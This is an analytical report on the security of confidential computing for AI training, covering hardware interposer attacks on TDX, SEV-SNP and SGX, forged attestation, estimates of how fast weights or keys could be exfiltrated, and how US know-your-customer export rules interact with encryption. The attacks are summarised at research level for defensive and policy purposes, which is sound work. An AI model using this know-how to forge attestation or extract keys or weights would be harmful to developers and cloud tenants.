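In October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and the server. An interposer can observe or alter the data passing between the processor and its memory. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt that data, but their encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place under the same key always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who watches for repetitions can sometimes work out the contents.

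The encryption also lacks a property called freshness, so the processor cannot check whether encrypted data is the latest version or an old copy. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers was stronger in these respects but could cover only 512 megabytes. The protection on server chips is weaker so that it can cover up to a terabyte.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, recovered an attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, could both read and alter memory traffic, and defeated protections on SGX and SEV-SNP. Both attacks worked only on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. SecurityWeek reported that the Battering RAM team thought rogue cloud employees, technicians and police could get the brief physical access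 the attack needed. Someone could also tamper with memory modules during manufacture or shipping.

The WireTap group then extended its work to DDR5, the memory current servers use. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, report that their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered a signing key from a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD added to stop earlier attacks on encrypted memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that the group forged an Intel report containing nonsensical measurements, which still passed at the highest trust level.

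TEE.fail could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to do so. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits. Its interposer works at the memory's full speed and drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. The device costs less than $200, and the attacker needs brief physical access only once, after which they can work entirely through software.

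The DDRop team read a victim's memory on Intel's TDX and then restored the machine so that its attestation showed no change. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that this worked only in TDX's default mode. A stronger optional mode would stop it, but in either mode an attacker could forge the attestation of a machine that the attacker had started. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing.

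| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers obtained or altered | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUThor, August 2026 | An account on the same computer | Control of the host, on four workstation GPUs | Nvidia issued a security notice |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Control of the host | Users' prompts | Intel and AMD leave prevention to software developers |
| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the host and its firmware | Protected memory and false attestation | AMD issued firmware, with more due in December |
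| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the host | Processor state and a disk key | AMD issued fixes |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Physical access and control of the host | An SGX attestation key | Out of scope for Intel |
| Battering RAM, October 2025 | Same | Protected memory on DDR4 servers | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Same | Intel attestation keys and an AMD tenant's signing key | Same, though Intel updated its revocation lists |
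| DDRop, September 2026 | Same | Protected memory and false attestation on TDX | Both had already excluded attacks of this kind |

### What TEE.fail meant for GPU attestation

A developer's key service checks a report from the CPU and another from the GPU, and the GPU's report depends partly on the CPU's. The developer relies on software in the protected virtual machine to confirm that the GPU in the report is the one attached to the machine, and on the CPU's report to confirm that this software is trustworthy.

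Chuang and colleagues broke the attestation chain at the CPU. With an Intel attestation key, they could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, then present a valid GPU report from a different computer as if it came from that machine. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a tool for running software inside TDX. One of the applications was an interface to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without protection.

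The GPU's own signing key remained secret, and the report from the other computer was genuine. But in the earlier example of a 60-gigabyte model, the same attack could cause the key service to release the decryption key to a machine whose owner could read everything. A CPU that the provider does not own might also put a developer at risk, because the developer's key service may accept a report signed by any genuine Intel processor.

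Intel can limit the damage from a stolen key by revoking it, but only if it knows about the theft. After the researchers set up an automated program that produced false reports, Intel updated the revocation lists that verifiers use to reject compromised keys. It warned that verifiers with an old copy of the list would still accept the false reports.

The attack also complicates comparisons between CPUs and GPUs. In September 2025, Chrapek and colleagues judged that protected CPUs could be more secure than protected GPUs, because CPUs encrypt their memory while the H100 relies on having its memory inside the processor's package. However, a server CPU's memory is on separate modules that someone can physically reach. The attacks published in October showed that encrypted memory can be vulnerable when its wiring is exposed, and nobody appears to have published a comparable attack on the H100's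 memory.

### Stealing a key and stealing a model

Few of these demonstrations involved a large model, and none involved the weights of a frontier model in training. Size alone defeats many side channels. In *PAGE404*, two programs that were deliberately signalling to each other across partitions managed 15,500 bits a second, with about 5% of the bits wrong. At that rate, the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would take decades to copy:

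16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 15,500 bits per second ≈ 10⁹ seconds, or about 33 years

A side channel without a cooperating sender would usually be slower still, and the same is broadly true of signals that escape through the air. *Kraken* (2026) measured electromagnetic emissions from GPUs and found that a language model on an RTX 4090, a consumer card, leaked information related to its weights even at some distance. According to the paper, extraction is hard because models have billions or trillions of weights, but a thief may need far fewer if the developer adapted a public model by changing only a small part of it. A frontier developer's base model, however, is not public.

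An encryption key is much smaller than a model, typically 256 bits, so a leak far too slow to copy a model may be fast enough to reveal the key to its checkpoint. The attacker would still need a copy of the encrypted checkpoint, which the provider often stores. Skyfall and TEE.fail both recovered keys, but neither team tested a system that held a frontier model.

Physical interception avoids that speed limit because the wires carry data at full speed. Gu and colleagues cite studies from 2020 and 2021 that reconstructed models by recording traffic on memory and PCIe connections. Encryption on those connections now makes this much harder. The Mior and DDRop teams got around the encryption by reading memory in the clear, but this works only for data in the CPU's memory. In a large training run, an attacker who read one server's memory would get only the small part of the weights held there,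 unless that memory also contained a key to the rest.

Leaked information about a model's architecture is less damaging than leaked weights. It might save a competitor some research, but it does not let the competitor run the model.

### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD have not fixed the weakness behind the October 2025 attacks, which they say is outside their threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position on such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on a related attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it cannot change the encryption in existing chips with an update.

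This position is reasonable if the customer trusts the company that runs the building. A hospital, for example, might trust a large cloud company as an institution but worry about a hacked hypervisor or a dishonest administrator working remotely. The cloud company also wants to keep intruders away from its servers, so the hospital can rely on it for physical security. For this customer, full protection against interposers might not be worth the extra cost or the loss of memory capacity.

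The argument becomes circular when the customer wants protection from the cloud provider itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, says that cloud providers usually rely on background checks and access audits, which it calls "administrative rather than cryptographic". It presents confidential computing as a way to replace these with protection enforced by the chip. But if the chip's protection holds only while nobody tampers with the server, the customer is again relying on background checks and audits to stop the provider's staff from tampering. Schneier (2025) wrote in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

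Schneier is right about what a developer in Anthropic's position would want, since its provider may also be its competitor. Intel and AMD never promised this much in their technical documents, but others have described the technology less carefully. Asad and Grunseid list "someone with physical access" among those who could otherwise read a model, and write that confidential computing "closes this gap". Nvidia's design papers list a recording device on the CPU's memory among the basic physical attacks the design resists. But Nvidia relies on Intel's and AMD's encryption to protect that memory, and both companies exclude this attack from the threats they defend against. A developer that read only Nvidia's papers could easily think it was protected against the attack, though no vendor offers that protection.

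AMD has also made exceptions for attacks outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that requires physical access, and the company released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra precaution. AMD could repair that flaw with new firmware, whereas fixing the weakness in memory encryption probably requires new hardware. This suggests that vendors consider the cost of a repair, as well as the threat model, when deciding what to fix.

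Confidential computing is useful against a provider even with this exclusion. If every known software flaw is fixed, the provider has to send someone to alter the hardware, which takes more planning, involves more people and may leave physical evidence.

### Guards, cameras, tamper detection and proof of location

One answer to the circularity problem is to protect the building by other means. Guards and locked racks address the interposer attacks most directly, since someone has to touch the server or its parts at least once. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes only minutes to install, so guards would have to control every visit, including routine repairs. The guards would also have to answer to the developer or another independent party. Inspecting parts on arrival could help against tampering during shipping. None of the research on these attacks tested whether guards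 or inspections would stop a determined provider.

Evidence about cameras is equally scarce. Recording could deter a technician from tampering or help an investigation afterwards, but whoever watched the footage would have to recognise an unauthorised change, and the developer would still have to trust the provider about which machines the cameras showed.

There is some technical evidence on tamper detection, mostly about its limits. The interposer in TEE.fail slowed the server's memory, which the owner or a tenant could notice. DDRop ran at full speed and so removed that sign. The TDXRay team found that their software-based monitoring caused unusual activity that a program inside the protected virtual machine could detect. Such an alarm would be useful to a developer, who could run it inside their own virtual machine, but it would not reveal an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

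Chip makers can also build tamper protection into the hardware. In *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, Amir (2026) reported in November that AMD was adding protection to the back of its Versal Gen 2 chips. These are programmable chips, not the server processors or GPUs used for frontier training. Protecting the back of a chip would also not by itself stop an interposer, because the interposer attaches to the memory outside the chip.

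Proof of location is meant to show that a machine is in a secure data centre rather than an attacker's workshop, which ordinary attestation does not show. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation to check a server. An attacker could divert such a connection so that a customer checked a genuine server but sent its data to a malicious one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

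Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to check the location of their machines or the cloud they run in. Some are also drawing up lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, and will send secrets only to those. A frontier developer could do the same, since it knows which servers it rents. A key stolen from a processor not on its list would then be useless against it. The reports include no test of how well these checks resist a hostile data-centre operator.

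Even a perfect location check would not protect a developer from tampering by its own provider. If Anthropic used one at Colossus, the check would confirm only that the machines were in SpaceX's building. To rule out tampering there, Anthropic would need its own guards or inspectors, or hardware whose maker includes physical attacks in its threat model.

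## Know-your-customer rules and confidentiality

Confidential computing is meant to stop a compute provider from seeing a tenant's work. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules make a provider find out who its customers are and, in some versions, report what they use the service for. Banks have long followed such rules to prevent money laundering. Applied to compute, they seem to conflict with confidentiality, and the argument for a conflict has three steps:

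1. The rules require a provider to know what its customers are training.
2. Confidential computing prevents the provider from knowing this.
3. A provider therefore cannot follow the rules and also offer confidential computing.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department proposed a detailed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud computing in January 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes two main duties for American providers. They would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in training a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity.

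AGORA's public archive of AI laws includes the text of the proposal as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). A provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of every login. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The rule would not apply if the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. It would also cover dedicated and bare-metal servers, which frontier developers usually rent.

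A provider would have to report a training run once it had "knowledge" of it. The term comes from export law, where it has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, it includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer that awareness from wilful blindness.

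President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and President Biden added the training reports in his October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce does not appear to have finalized either proposed requirement.

In May 2025, BIS issued guidance warning that a cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, would use the provider's machines to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also published a list of warning signs, but it did not create a general duty to identify customers.

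Congress has considered going further. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, advised companies to expect more customer verification and more paperwork for each transaction. Mondaq's article of the same title noted that the Senate version had sponsors from both parties, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. In June, two House members introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported that it would allow providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce.

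In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules so that Nvidia could apply to sell its H200 chip to China. One condition was that the buyer check its own customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called the H200 policy ambiguous and hard to enforce, and described cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

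The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed remote access to advanced chips in November, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Until then, American export law had largely ignored rented compute. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally have bought them.

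The new rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre abroad starts serving such companies later, its owner or operator may need a licence too. Data centres that already served them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. The rule could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

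Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips

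A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips, so it would be far over the limit. The calculation includes all the chips in one data centre, or in several that work as a unit.

The rule applies to chips that leave the United States or change use abroad, so it does not appear to cover a cluster in Tennessee or Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act and the 2024 proposal would cover such clusters.

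California nearly adopted its own know-your-customer rule in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required operators of very large clusters to identify any customer that bought enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and be able to shut down the customer's machines. Its successor, SB 53, does not include these duties.

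### What a provider has to know

A provider can have four degrees of knowledge about what a customer is training. It can know the customer's identity, including its owners. It can know how much compute the customer uses. It can know the type of workload, such as training, inference or a weather simulation. Finally, it can know the content: the data, the code, the weights, and what the finished model can do. Only the last of these requires access to the material that a developer most wants to protect.

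| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Identity | Amount | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal, customer identification | Not final | Foreign customers and owners | No | No | No |
| 2024 proposal, training reports | Not final; underlying order revoked | Foreign customers | Yes | Large-scale training | The model's potential for misuse |
| May 2025 guidance | Matters mainly where the November rule does not apply | Headquarters | No threshold | Training | Military or weapons purpose, if known |
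| January 2026 chip-export rule, customer checks | In force | Remote users of the exported chips | No | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign users | Left to later rules | Left to later rules | Left to later rules |
| November 2026 rule | In force, open to comment | Headquarters and ultimate parent | Above 12 million TPP | Only for an exemption | No |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Very large customers | Enough to train a covered model | Whether the customer meant to train one | No |

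The first premise is therefore false for most of these rules. The November rule, the strictest now in force, depends on who the customer is and how much compute it gets. A Chinese company above the threshold needs a licensed data centre and an American company does not, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

The 2024 proposal defined reportable models partly by their capabilities, which a provider cannot determine from an invoice. But Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for deciding which models qualified. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. If Commerce had set the conditions by size, as Biden's order did for the interim, providers would have needed to know the amount and type of the work but not its content.

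The proposal partly supports the first premise. In the AGORA text, providers would have had to describe each year the tools they used to detect reportable training runs. This assumes that they look for such runs, but it does not require the tools to read a customer's data. The reports would also have covered the customer's training practices and how it secured the weights. A provider would normally have to get those details from the customer, with or without encryption.

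The May 2025 guidance concerns a model's purpose, which is harder to observe than anything else in the table. Even if nothing were encrypted and the provider could read every file, it would struggle to tell whether a model that analyses satellite images was for farmers or for an army. The customer's name, owners and other contracts would usually be better evidence of the model's purpose.

One part of the November rule depends on the type of workload. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 GPUs in Malaysia may need a licensed data centre to train a language model but not to run a recommender. When a customer claims this exemption, someone has to check that the workload is a recommender.

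### What encryption leaves visible

Confidential computing hides content well when it works, but it was not designed to hide the rental itself. The provider still has the contract, payment details, chip-hour bills, and readings of power and network traffic.

These records are enough to calculate an upper limit on the compute in a training run. Suppose that a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform

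20,000 × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations

Real training runs get much less than the peak speed. At 40%, which is fairly typical, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. Biden's order and SB 1047 both included a threshold of 10²⁶, so based on billing records alone, this customer could have passed it but probably did not. The provider might narrow the estimate with power readings or by asking the customer. Under SB 1047 the provider would not have needed to narrow it, because its duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, whether or not the customer trained one.

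A provider can also partly see what type of workload a customer is running. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs work at the same pace for weeks, exchange gradients at regular intervals, and periodically write a large checkpoint to storage. In a service that answers users' questions, GPUs work in small groups, and traffic rises and falls with demand, much of it to and from the internet. Encryption hides the contents of the traffic, but the provider can still observe these patterns.

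The second premise is therefore true of a workload's content, mostly false of its type, and false of the customer's identity and the amount of compute used. A know-your-customer rule conflicts with confidentiality only if it requires providers to check content themselves, and no rule now in force does.

### The case for using providers

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for KYC in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They argued that controls on rented compute could be more precise than controls on chips. Blocking a chip sale blocks every use of the chip, and a government has little control over the chip once it has allowed the sale. A compute provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Egan and Heim wanted the duties to apply only above a threshold high enough to exclude nearly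 everyone except frontier developers, and they wanted the government to adjust it as technology changed.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for providers in regulation: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules against those who break them. It also argues that providers mostly already have the non-confidential information needed to determine how much compute a workload has used and whether it is training or inference. If so, a provider can verify a good deal without weakening its customers' security. The argument is strong for the amount of compute, which providers already measure, but less certain for the type of workload, because nobody appears to have published a test of classifying workloads on frontier clusters whose tenants were trying to disguise their work.

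The four roles are also hard to combine when the provider has its own models. A provider that verifies a competitor's training run learns about it, and a provider with a duty to enforce the rules has a lawful reason to cut off the competitor's compute. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats balancing confidentiality and oversight as a critical challenge, and for a company in Anthropic's position, the provider's own interests are a large part of that challenge.

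Critics of the 2024 proposal were mostly concerned about ordinary cloud customers. Industry groups complained about the cost and feared that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, leaving the United States with less oversight than before. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* pointed out that the definition of a covered service was broad enough to include proxy services and the systems that look up website addresses. Civil-liberties advocates worry that identity checks for basic internet services would expose journalists, dissidents and others with good reason to stay anonymous.

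These are good objections to the identification duty as Commerce drafted it, since it had no minimum amount of compute and applied even to a foreign student renting one small server. They are much weaker against a rule for customers that rent hundreds or thousands of AI chips. Nobody rents a frontier cluster anonymously. A contract of that size already involves lawyers and credit checks, and it is usually announced in a press release. The November rule's threshold avoids most of these objections.

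### Can a customer fool the classifier?

A customer that wanted to hide a training run could try to disguise its power use and traffic, but much of what makes training recognisable also makes it efficient. Disrupting the regular exchange of gradients, for example, generally slows the run, though a determined state-backed customer might accept the delay.

Even when customers are honest, a provider that relied on traffic patterns alone would mistake some scientific simulations for AI training and some AI training for inference. Some simulations keep thousands of processors working in step for weeks, as AI training does. Reinforcement learning, which now takes up a growing share of training, looks like inference for much of the time because the model generates large amounts of text and then learns from the results.

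*PAGE404* reports 94% accuracy at recognising which of ten known programs a neighbour was running, and a provider can observe much more than a neighbour can. But identifying an unfamiliar program is harder, particularly if its owner is trying to disguise it. At a 6% error rate, a provider with 1,000 large customers would misjudge about 60 of them. Classification is best used to decide which customers to question, because it is too unreliable to serve as proof either way.

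Disguising a workload matters less when rules are based on the amount of compute a customer uses. A customer can make training look like inference, but it can hardly hide 20,000 GPUs from the company that rents them out. It could, however, divide the work among several providers, each seeing only part of it. The November rule counts linked data centres together but has no obvious way to do the same for unrelated providers, unless BIS compares their records. Dividing one run among distant sites makes it slower and harder to manage, though less so than a few years ago.

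### Classification as a leak

A regulator can use certain signals to tell whether a cluster is training a model, and the provider can use the same signals to tell how the training is going. Regular checkpoints show that a run is under way, and their size gives a rough idea of the model's size. Frequent restarts suggest trouble. A sudden shift from training traffic to user traffic may mean that a launch is near. Anthropic's warning to investors about what its cloud providers might learn concerned this kind of information.

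This leak would exist without KYC rules, because a provider can see these patterns anyway and needs some of this information to run the machines. But a duty to classify workloads would give the provider a reason to collect the data systematically, keep it and employ people to interpret it. If the provider also trains models, those people would be producing competitive intelligence, even if unintentionally.

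A developer could protect itself by padding its traffic or smoothing its power use, but a classifier would be unable to distinguish this from an attempt to evade the rules. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether a known developer may disguise its workload from a competing provider, which the present rules do not address. The simplest solution is to exempt customers from classification when their identity is already enough to determine how the rules apply. For other customers, a provider could take only coarse measurements, delete them after a short period, and withhold them from its own model developers.

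### When not looking counts as knowing

The definition of "knowledge" in export regulations is meant to prevent people from escaping liability by avoiding facts. Under those regulations, awareness of a high probability is inferred from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance" of facts. Confidential computing therefore may not protect a provider legally, even though the provider cannot report what it cannot see. Some lawyers could go further and argue that a provider that sells encrypted computing has chosen not to look, and is wilfully blind to everything its customers do.

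Offering confidential computing to all customers, to protect them from theft, does not seem to amount to wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that offers the technology to everyone has no particular fact in mind. It also has a legitimate reason, because RAND recommends confidential computing for any developer that wants to withstand leading state agencies. However, the *Global-Tech* test is not the export-control definition, and no court appears to have applied either to confidential computing.

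BIS's general advice to exporters similarly allows a company to rely on what a customer says unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires more. If there are warning signs, the company has to inquire. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind" by cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business.

Even with encryption, a compute provider can still see the information it receives in the normal course of business. A provider is avoiding facts if it tells its sales staff not to ask who owns a customer, or deletes login records so that nobody can connect them with China. The same is true if it sees a newly formed company rent thousands of GPUs with money from an unexplained source and asks no questions. In these cases the provider's liability would be based on what it knew or refused to learn about the customer, so encrypting the customer's memory would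 not protect it.

Under its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. Because this is an express duty, a provider cannot simply wait for warning signs, and not knowing who owns a customer is especially hard to defend. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese-headquartered users, so providers may also face questions about what they knew before November.

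The hardest case is a customer that has raised suspicion and then asks for confidential computing, which would prevent the provider from inspecting its workload. The request is not evidence of wrongdoing, because an honest developer would make it too. But a provider that was relying on inspection now has to resolve its doubts by checking the customer's owners or references, or through a licence application, and it should decline the business if it cannot.

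### Reports from inside the protected environment

Some researchers want the hardware to report the facts regulators need, so that the provider does not have to inspect the customer's work. A small program inside the protected environment would record a few facts about the job, such as the number of operations and whether the chips were training a model. The hardware would sign this attested usage report, as it signs reports on its firmware. The provider or the regulator could then check the facts without seeing the weights, data or code.

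Yonadav Shavit set out an early version in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In this scheme, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer keeps a record of its training run and later shows an inspector that the fingerprints match that record, partly by repeating sections of the run. The inspector also needs to know where the world's large stocks of chips are, or a developer could train on unregistered ones. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) also proposed building such functions into AI chips, with privacy protections for their users.

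Attested reports would suit the recommender exemption particularly well. A Chinese shopping company could prove that its rented GPUs ran only an approved recommendation program, so the data centre would not have to inspect shoppers' purchases. The same method could replace guesses about other customers' traffic patterns.

Frontier training runs are hard to attest because today's protected environments each cover only a server or a rack, and a report on one run would have to combine thousands of them. The signatures on these reports are also only as reliable as the hardware, and TEE.fail showed that attestation reports can be forged.

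But that weakness is less serious here than it was for the weights. Exploiting it requires physical access, which a provider trying to steal weights has, but a customer trying to deceive a regulator usually lacks and would need the provider's help to get. Attested reports could therefore work reasonably well when the provider is honest and the customer is not, but badly if the two cooperate.

The third problem is that the developer has to let someone else's program run where it keeps its weights. Even a narrow reporting program could contain a flaw or a hidden function. Limiting its reports to a few numbers in a fixed format would stop it from sending out a model, but not an encryption key, which is short enough to fit. The developer would want to inspect the code, and the regulator would want to be sure that the developer had not altered it. Attestation can satisfy both if they agree on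 one version, though they would have to agree again after each update.

No current rule requires attested reports, and no provider appears to offer them for frontier training. The reports cannot reveal a model's purpose. They would be most useful for establishing the size and type of a workload. Providers can already estimate both, so the main benefit of the reports is to make those estimates harder to dispute while revealing less information.

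### Customer records in a competitor's hands

KYC records are sensitive even if they contain nothing about the model. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to log the internet address and time of each access to a foreign customer's account. A competitor could use such a log to learn where a developer's engineers work, when a team is unusually busy, and perhaps which outside contractors the developer uses. Ownership records could reveal investors that the developer had not announced.

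The proposal required providers to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and to limit access to them, by encryption or other means, to employees who needed them. But under the AGORA text, these limits "need not apply" when a provider shares threat information with other American providers or industry groups. Several of those providers also train frontier models. The exception makes sense for stopping hackers, but Commerce should have stated that it did not cover a legitimate developer's ownership or login records.

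The training reports would have revealed more, because they would have covered the estimated compute, the expected start and finish dates, and the measures protecting the weights. This information would have gone through the provider, so a French developer renting from an American company with its own models would have had to tell a competitor when it expected to finish training its next model and how it protected the weights.

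This leak is avoidable, because the sensitive details do not need to pass through the provider. Biden's order required the developers of the most powerful models to report directly to the government. A similar rule could require foreign developers to file those details with Commerce, while the provider separately confirms the customer's identity and chip-hours, which it already has. Commerce could then compare the two filings. An outside firm could also hold the identity documents and tell the provider only whether the customer had passed the identity check, as often happens in banking.

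### A known American developer on a dedicated cluster

When a developer like Anthropic rents a whole cluster in the United States from a company that also trains models, the provider knows the customer's identity before negotiations begin and learns the amount of compute from the contract. In Anthropic's case, the public also knows the approximate amount.

Hardly any of the rules would require more. The 2024 proposal would have exempted the developer if its beneficial owners were all American, even if foreign investors held small stakes without control. The November rule does not apply because the machines are in the United States and the developer is neither headquartered in nor owned from an arms-embargoed country. SB 1047 would have required the most, including a shutdown capability and a record of the customer's identity, but would not have required the provider to read anything inside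 the cluster.

The provider can therefore give this developer as much confidentiality as the technology allows and still obey every KYC rule. If the provider claimed to need access to the training data or weights for compliance, the developer would have good reason to be suspicious. The contract could prevent this dispute by listing the records the provider may keep for legal purposes and barring the provider's own model developers from using them. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already does part of this by limiting CoreWeave to statistics that do not reveal OpenAI's data.

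### An unknown customer of a foreign reseller

Now suppose that an American company runs a data centre in Malaysia and rents 4,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to a company that the provider has never dealt with, which wants confidential computing. The capacity comes to

4,000 × 15,824 ≈ 63 million TPP

which is more than five times the threshold in the November rule. If the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, the data centre needs a licence. The reseller's presence in the middle makes no difference, because the rule covers indirect access as well as direct.

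Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

To identify a customer, the provider needs the customer's name, its owners, and evidence that both are genuine. Reading the customer's files would help little, since a company in Taiwan or California could train a model on Chinese text and a Chinese company could train one entirely in English. Confidential computing does not hide the identifying information from the provider, but a reseller can hide it.

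The 2024 proposal would have left a gap here, because resellers could have kept their customers' names from the provider. The provider would have had to ensure that the reseller had a written identification programme, and to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to correct its faults. Withholding the names would have protected them from a provider that might be a competitor, but it would have meant trusting the reseller to check customers honestly. Under the November rule, a provider takes a serious risk if it accepts a reseller's general assurance about 4,000 GPUs, because it has to consider who ultimately uses them.

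If the reseller refuses to name its customer, citing commercial secrecy, it could give the name to an independent checker or directly to BIS instead. If it refuses that too, the provider has a clear warning sign and should withhold the machines. If the provider supplies them anyway, the authorities could well infer that it was aware of a high probability that the customer was Chinese.

The customer might instead admit that it is Chinese and say that it runs a recommender system. The provider needs to know about the workload only in this case, and confidential computing makes the claim harder to check. Traffic patterns might expose an obvious lie but would not prove the claim true. Until attested reports are available, it is safer for the data centre to apply for a licence and let BIS decide how much evidence it needs.
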